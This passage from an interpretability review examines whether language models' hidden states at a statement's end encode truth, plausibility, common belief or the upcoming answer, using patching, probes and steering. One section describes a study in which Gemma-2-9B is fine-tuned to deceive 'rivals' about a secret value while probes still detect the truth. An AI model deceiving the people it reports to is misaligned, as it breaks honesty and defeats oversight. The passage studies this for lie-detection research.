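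Heads chosen this way can influence a model. But an added vector can be larger than any difference that occurs naturally, so a successful shift does not show that the model ordinarily gets its truth information from those heads.

Each head's probe accuracy is at least stable within a model family. Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Stays in the Family*, scored each head by how well a probe on its output distinguished answers that fit the supplied context from ones that did not. The scores of base models and their multimodal descendants correlated at about 0.77 to 0.98 when the probing data were comparable. The correlation between Vicuna-7B and the unrelated Mistral-7B was close to zero. This stability does not show that a model uses the signal to answer, because further training could preserve an unused signal just as well.

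Heads whose activations support accurate probes can be poor places to intervene. In *COMPASS*, Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026) applied inference-time intervention to mathematics problems, using probes that predict whether the model will answer correctly. On one benchmark, MATH-500, steering the heads with the best probes lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 40.8% to 23.6% and that of Qwen3-4B from 53.8% to 30.6%.

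Dutta and colleagues did better by choosing heads by how far the added vector would push the model's first word towards words that usually begin a correct answer. They studied success at mathematics rather than the truth of statements, but the contrast between the selection methods is the same. Tiwari and colleagues found that, when selecting individual features, it also helps to consider how active each feature is. On their truth probe, this selection flipped 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the features most aligned with the probe.

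Pandey's data give a rough measure of the gap for judgments about statements. Most of that study relies on a measure that takes less compute than patching, the size of the average difference in a head's output between right and wrong answers. Like probe accuracy, it shows how a head's output varies, not whether the model uses the variation. Its correlation with the patching effects was between 0.41 and 0.61 across the three models. By this measure, Llama-3.1-8B appears to share 21 of its top 32 heads between the two tasks, whereas patching found only 3 shared heads among the top 15.

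A score based on direct influence over the output words, like the one in *COMPASS*, can miss heads that affect the answer indirectly. In LLaMA-2-70b-chat, attention layers before 40 have almost no direct effect on the choice between "True" and "False", so such a score would probably miss all 46 heads that patching found in layers 19 to 23.

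## Truth, plausibility or the coming answer

Copying the full stop's hidden state from the Toronto prompt into the Chicago prompt moves LLaMA-2-13B's answer towards TRUE. The Toronto statement is true and the Chicago statement is false, but they also differ in other ways. They name different cities, and "Toronto" appears with "Canada" more often in ordinary text than "Chicago" does. "Canada" is also more probable after "The city of Toronto is in" than after "The city of Chicago is in", more people believe the Toronto statement, and the model is about to label it TRUE.

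A state could produce much the same patching map whether it encoded truth, plausibility or the coming answer, and its position at the end of the statement doesn't show which one it encodes. To tell them apart, researchers need statements for which these properties don't match.

### The swapped word

The simplest alternative is that the model's state at the full stop contains a copy of the city's name, which later attention heads look up and compare with the country. A property common to all true statements would not depend on the names, so one test is to learn a direction from some city-country pairs and check whether it also works on others.

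*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* used pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". On 45 pairs about common facts, a single direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B separated true from false statements in held-out pairs with an AUC of 0.938. Recognizing a particular word could not produce this result, because the held-out pairs contain different words.

Ending every sentence with a full stop affected the results. The sentences in each pair differ in their last word, so without the full stop the comparison partly measures the difference between two words. Without it, the average AUC across six models was 0.534 at the embeddings, where it should have been 0.5 because the model had not yet computed anything. Leaving out the full stop also made truth look simpler than it was. The advantage of a full probe over a single direction shrank from 0.094 to 0.016, because the last word's identity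 was nearly enough to separate the pair.

### "Paris is not in France"

Association and probability are more serious alternative explanations. Association is how closely a subject and an object go together, regardless of what the statement says about them. Probability is how likely the text is under the model. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that truth in natural text is correlated with style, topic and how often a phrase occurs. A model could therefore label many statements correctly without representing truth at all.

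Negation separates these properties. "The city of Paris is not in France" is false, but Paris and France are still closely associated. The last word is also likely, since LLaMA-2-70B assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country after "The city of Paris is not in". Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between a statement's truth and the log-probability this model assigns to it.

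| Statements | Correlation between truth and log-probability |
|---|---|
| Cities | 0.85 |
| Spanish translations | 0.95 |
| Negated cities | −0.63 |
| Negated translations | −0.89 |

A state that encoded only probability would therefore get most affirmative statements right and most negated ones wrong. Some directions behave this way. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* found that a direction learned from affirmative statements ranked other affirmative statements with an AUC of 0.981 but negated ones with an AUC of 0.079, which is close to a complete reversal. A direction learned at the same layer from both kinds of statement reached 0.954 on the negated ones. A patch that replaces the whole hidden state at that layer therefore copies both a signal that "not" leaves unchanged, as it would leave association unchanged, and a signal much closer to truth.

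Marks and Tegmark offer a similar explanation for their plots of LLaMA-2-13B, in which the directions for city statements and their negations start out opposite and later align. They suggest that the model may first represent a feature such as close association and then, in later layers, a more abstract one that correlates with truth in both datasets.

They also trained probes on 10,000 passages that were neither true nor false. LLaMA-13B generated the passages, and each ended with either the most probable next token or the 100th most probable. These probes did well on Spanish translations, where probability and truth almost coincide, but worse than chance on some datasets where the two conflict. Probability alone therefore cannot explain how well truth probes generalize.

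To judge a negated statement correctly from its end, the model must first move information about "not" there. *How Language Models Process Negation* found that attention heads move this information to the last token of the phrase that "not" negates. In Llama-3.1-8B, after the attention step of layer 11, a single direction roughly separates that token's states with "not" from those without it. The same model separates true and false statements most clearly at layer 12, so the information needed for a correct judgment seems to reach the end of the statement in time.

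### Patching maps for negated statements

Du and colleagues made patching maps for negated city statements, using 215 pairs for Llama-3.1-8B and 218 for Mistral-7B. A pair might consist of the true statement "The city of Seattle is not in France" and the false statement "The city of Paris is not in France". The influential positions, including the country's name, were the same as for affirmative statements.

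Unlike the Chicago map, we can use these maps to test whether later layers simply turn "these two go together" into TRUE. With affirmative statements, the patch brings in a state from the more closely associated pair of places, and the answer moves towards TRUE. With negated statements, the state comes from the less closely associated pair, and the answer still moves towards TRUE. If later layers simply turned association into TRUE, the patch at "France" would have moved the answer towards FALSE in the negated statements.

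The maps are consistent with a more complicated use of association. The state at "France" might encode only whether the city and country go together, while later heads read "not" separately and reverse the result. All four labelled examples in these prompts are negated, so the model might not even need to process "not". It could learn from the examples to label mismatched places TRUE.

Prompts that mix affirmative and negated examples would remove that shortcut. A researcher could then copy the full stop's state from "The city of Paris is in France." into "The city of Paris is not in France." Both statements associate Paris with France, so a state that encoded only that association would leave the answer at FALSE. A state that encoded truth would move the answer towards TRUE, but so would one that separately encoded the association and whether the statement contains "not".

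### Shifting the state along a direction

As in the 70B model, Marks and Tegmark shifted the group (b) states in LLaMA-2-13B while it labelled Spanish translations. They used a direction computed from city statements by subtracting the average state for false ones from the average for true ones, so the names of particular cities and countries largely cancel. Measured by normalized differences in probability, adding this direction to the states of false translations had an effect of 0.77, and subtracting it from those of true translations had an effect of 0.90. A direction that logistic regression learned from the same city statements had effects of only 0.13 and 0.19, although the two directions classify the translations about equally well when used as probes.

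A probe direction derived in the same way from likely and unlikely text, which has no truth value, had effects of 0.70 and 0.54. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this may be because truth and probability correlate at 0.95 on the translations they used for testing, and they list the result among their unanswered questions. Much of the city direction's effect could likewise come from plausibility.

Adding negated cities to the training data should help to cancel association, because association favours true statements in one half of the data and false ones in the other. The effects rose to 0.85 and 0.97, as expected if they depended on truth. But for number comparisons, adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements lowered the effects from 0.71 and 0.79 to 0.26 and 0.53.

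The next step is to shift the states of negated translations, where truth and probability correlate at −0.89. The shift should still move false statements towards TRUE if the direction represents truth, but further towards FALSE if it represents plausibility. Marks and Tegmark report this test only for affirmative translations.

### What people believe

Negated statements cannot separate truth from common belief, because people who believe that Paris is in France also reject the statement that it is not. Separating the two requires false statements that many people believe, which Marks and Tegmark left out.

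Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Charles Darwin. They compared false statements that people of the figure's time accepted, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves, with falsehoods on the same topics that the figure would have rejected. While the model played the character, a probe trained on Marks and Tegmark's data scored each statement at its final token.

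When the model played a historical character, the probe's scores fell less for falsehoods the character would have believed than for other falsehoods. This held for all 15 characters, whether a prompt or fine-tuning assigned the role. Both groups of statements are equally false, so the probe must respond to something besides present-day truth.

On a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one, the falsehoods believed at the time scored 0.43 after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning contributed only 0.05 of that, so they must have scored about 0.38 without it. The 0.38 might reflect the old texts that assert these falsehoods, or it might just mean that a claim about the aether is harder to judge than one about Chicago. Sturgeon and colleagues caution that such probes may track coherence, or how likely a statement is to appear, and they did not patch any states. A patching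 test would need misconceptions that the model labels FALSE, because for any others the model's judgment and popular opinion agree, and the patch could not tell them apart.

### Readiness to output TRUE

In the later layers, the state at the colon encodes the coming answer, and the state at the full stop could encode it too. Two labelled examples come before the Chicago statement, so at the full stop the model already has enough context to predict that the answer will be TRUE or FALSE. If it computes the label there, patching that state transfers the label.

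*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how easily the truth can be confused with the answer a model is about to give. A system prompt states a secret value, 0 or 1, and the model has to report it correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival. It answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change from trial to trial. When the model answers an ally, the truth and the required answer are the same, so a probe trained only on those trials could have learned either one.

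In the last layer of a version of Gemma-2-9B fine-tuned to mislead every rival, the probe tracked the required answer rather than the truth. On the rival trials, its AUC was 0.006 for the truth and therefore 0.994 for the required answer, which is always the opposite of the truth on these trials. A probe trained on both kinds of trial detected the truth perfectly, so the truth was still available at the position where the model was preparing a false answer. However, the prompt had stated the truth outright, and the probe may have detected only a retained copy of it.

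In ordinary TRUE/FALSE prompts, as in the trials with an ally, the correct label always matches the truth. The reversal between honest and lying prompts in LLaMA-2-70b-chat also suggests that some later states follow the answer the model is about to give.

The truth of a statement can differ from the answer a model is about to give, even when the model has not been instructed to deceive. *Represented but misread* reports that probes at the last position of the prompt read the truth of negated statements almost perfectly in all six base models. Several of these models made little use of that information in their answers, so their probes cannot have been reading only the coming answer.

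*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) found that in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct the direction from "invalid" to "valid" arguments is roughly parallel to the direction from false to true statements, most visibly in layers 50 to 55 of 64. Because the plots group examples by the model's own predictions, the shared direction may reflect either confusion between validity and truth or simply the model's readiness to give a favourable verdict.

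An experiment could rule out a stored label at the full stop by giving the statement before explaining the code. K could mean true and L false in half the runs, and the reverse in the others. Because the code comes later, the state at the full stop would be the same under both codes and could not contain the coming letter. If copying that state from the Toronto run favoured K under one code and L under the other, it would have to contain some information about the statement. Neither Marks and Tegmark nor Du and colleagues varied the labels in this way.

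### Other wordings and other contexts

Nearly all the patching maps come from short statements in a fixed template. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested how much readings of truth depend on such wording. They added typos, negated the statements, translated them into French and Spanish, and rearranged them into the word order of Yoda, the *Star Wars* character. They trained a new probe on each altered dataset, so a drop in accuracy could not come from applying an old probe to unfamiliar text.

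On the original simple statements, probes for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had an AUC of at least 0.96, which fell as the alterations made the text less probable to the model. The model's own true-or-false judgments worsened faster than the probes, with a slope of −0.64 against −0.43 for a linear probe. On a harder set of exam questions, probe accuracy declined even for questions the model had answered correctly in their original form. All the model families tested showed some decline.

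A patching map made from "The city of Chicago is in Canada." may therefore show the model at its best. If the wording were unusual, the true-or-false signal at the end of the statement might be weaker, or the model might have to compute it later, at the colon.

The template also puts the country last every time, so an effect there could come from the country's name or from the end of the statement. Putting the country first, as in "In Canada, the city of Chicago is.", would separate the two. The model then cannot compare the places until it reaches "Chicago".

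Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found that truth probes also respond to the sentences before a statement, often including ones that should make no difference to whether it is true. When they moved the representation of a premise along a probe's direction, the representation of a later hypothesis moved along it too. In the Chicago prompt, the preceding sentences are the labelled statements about Tokyo and Hanoi. The model's state at the full stop may partly depend on them, so a patching map made with other examples could look different.

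Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured how adding a background passage changes "truth vectors" in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. To get each vector, they told the model to support or to refute a statement, then subtracted its state before a false reply from its state before a true one. In early layers, the vectors with and without the passage were almost at right angles. The angle shrank in the middle layers and was smallest near layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo, but it never reached zero. Passages that contradicted what a model had learned turned the vector further than passages that agreed with it.

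These measurements reveal less about truth than their name suggests. If the label of a statement changed from true to false, both of its vectors would reverse, and the angle between them would stay the same. The angle therefore describes how a passage changes the difference between preparing to support a statement and preparing to refute it. Adarsh and colleagues also read the states at the last token of the prompt, a colon, so their results apply more directly to that position than to the full stop. For patching, the results suggest that a state copied from a prompt with one context may not work the same way in a prompt with another.

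The results may also depend on subject matter. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that directions specific to one domain influenced a Llama model's answers considerably more than general truth directions did. They mostly changed the model's confidence in answers it already got right. What a model encodes at the full stop after a statement about a city may therefore be partly specific to geography.

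### Moving a state between unrelated statements

Copying the full stop's state from the Tokyo statement into the Chicago prompt would test whether that state stores a verdict. Adding sources for which the rival readings predict different answers makes it easier to tell those readings apart. The target in the table is always "The city of Chicago is in Canada.", which the unaltered model labels FALSE.

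| Source of the full stop's state | Truth | Association or probability | Common belief | Coming label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The city of Tokyo is in Japan." | TRUE | TRUE | TRUE | TRUE |
| "The city of Paris is not in France." | FALSE | TRUE | FALSE | FALSE |
| "The city of Paris is not in Japan." | TRUE | FALSE | TRUE | TRUE |
| "Humans use only ten percent of their brains." | FALSE | TRUE | TRUE | FALSE |
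| "The city of Tokyo is in Japan.", after examples with reversed labels | TRUE | TRUE | TRUE | FALSE |

The fourth row assumes that the model knows the claim about brains is a misconception, and the fifth assumes that it follows the reversed labels. The model would also answer FALSE if the patch did nothing, so the experiment should also patch each source into a true target, where transferring "false" would change the answer.

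Even with these sources, the patch might transfer a matching pair of places, such as Tokyo and Japan, without any information about whether the statement is true. Averaging the states from many true statements would remove the individual names. The direction-shift test does nearly this by applying an average difference between city statements to Spanish translations. It is the closest existing experiment on facts about the world, but it cannot rule out that the difference reflects plausibility rather than truth.

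Chauhan and colleagues moved the states of single full stops between unrelated sentences, but they used facts given in the prompt rather than facts the model had learned about the world. In GPT-2, the full stop carried the content of a sentence such as "Ben is purple", so the difficulty with Tokyo and Japan is real, at least in some models.

No known study has patched the hidden state at the full stop of one statement about the world into an unrelated one and measured the model's choice between TRUE and FALSE. In LLaMA-2-13B, the experiment would take 40 patched runs per pair of statements, one for each layer.
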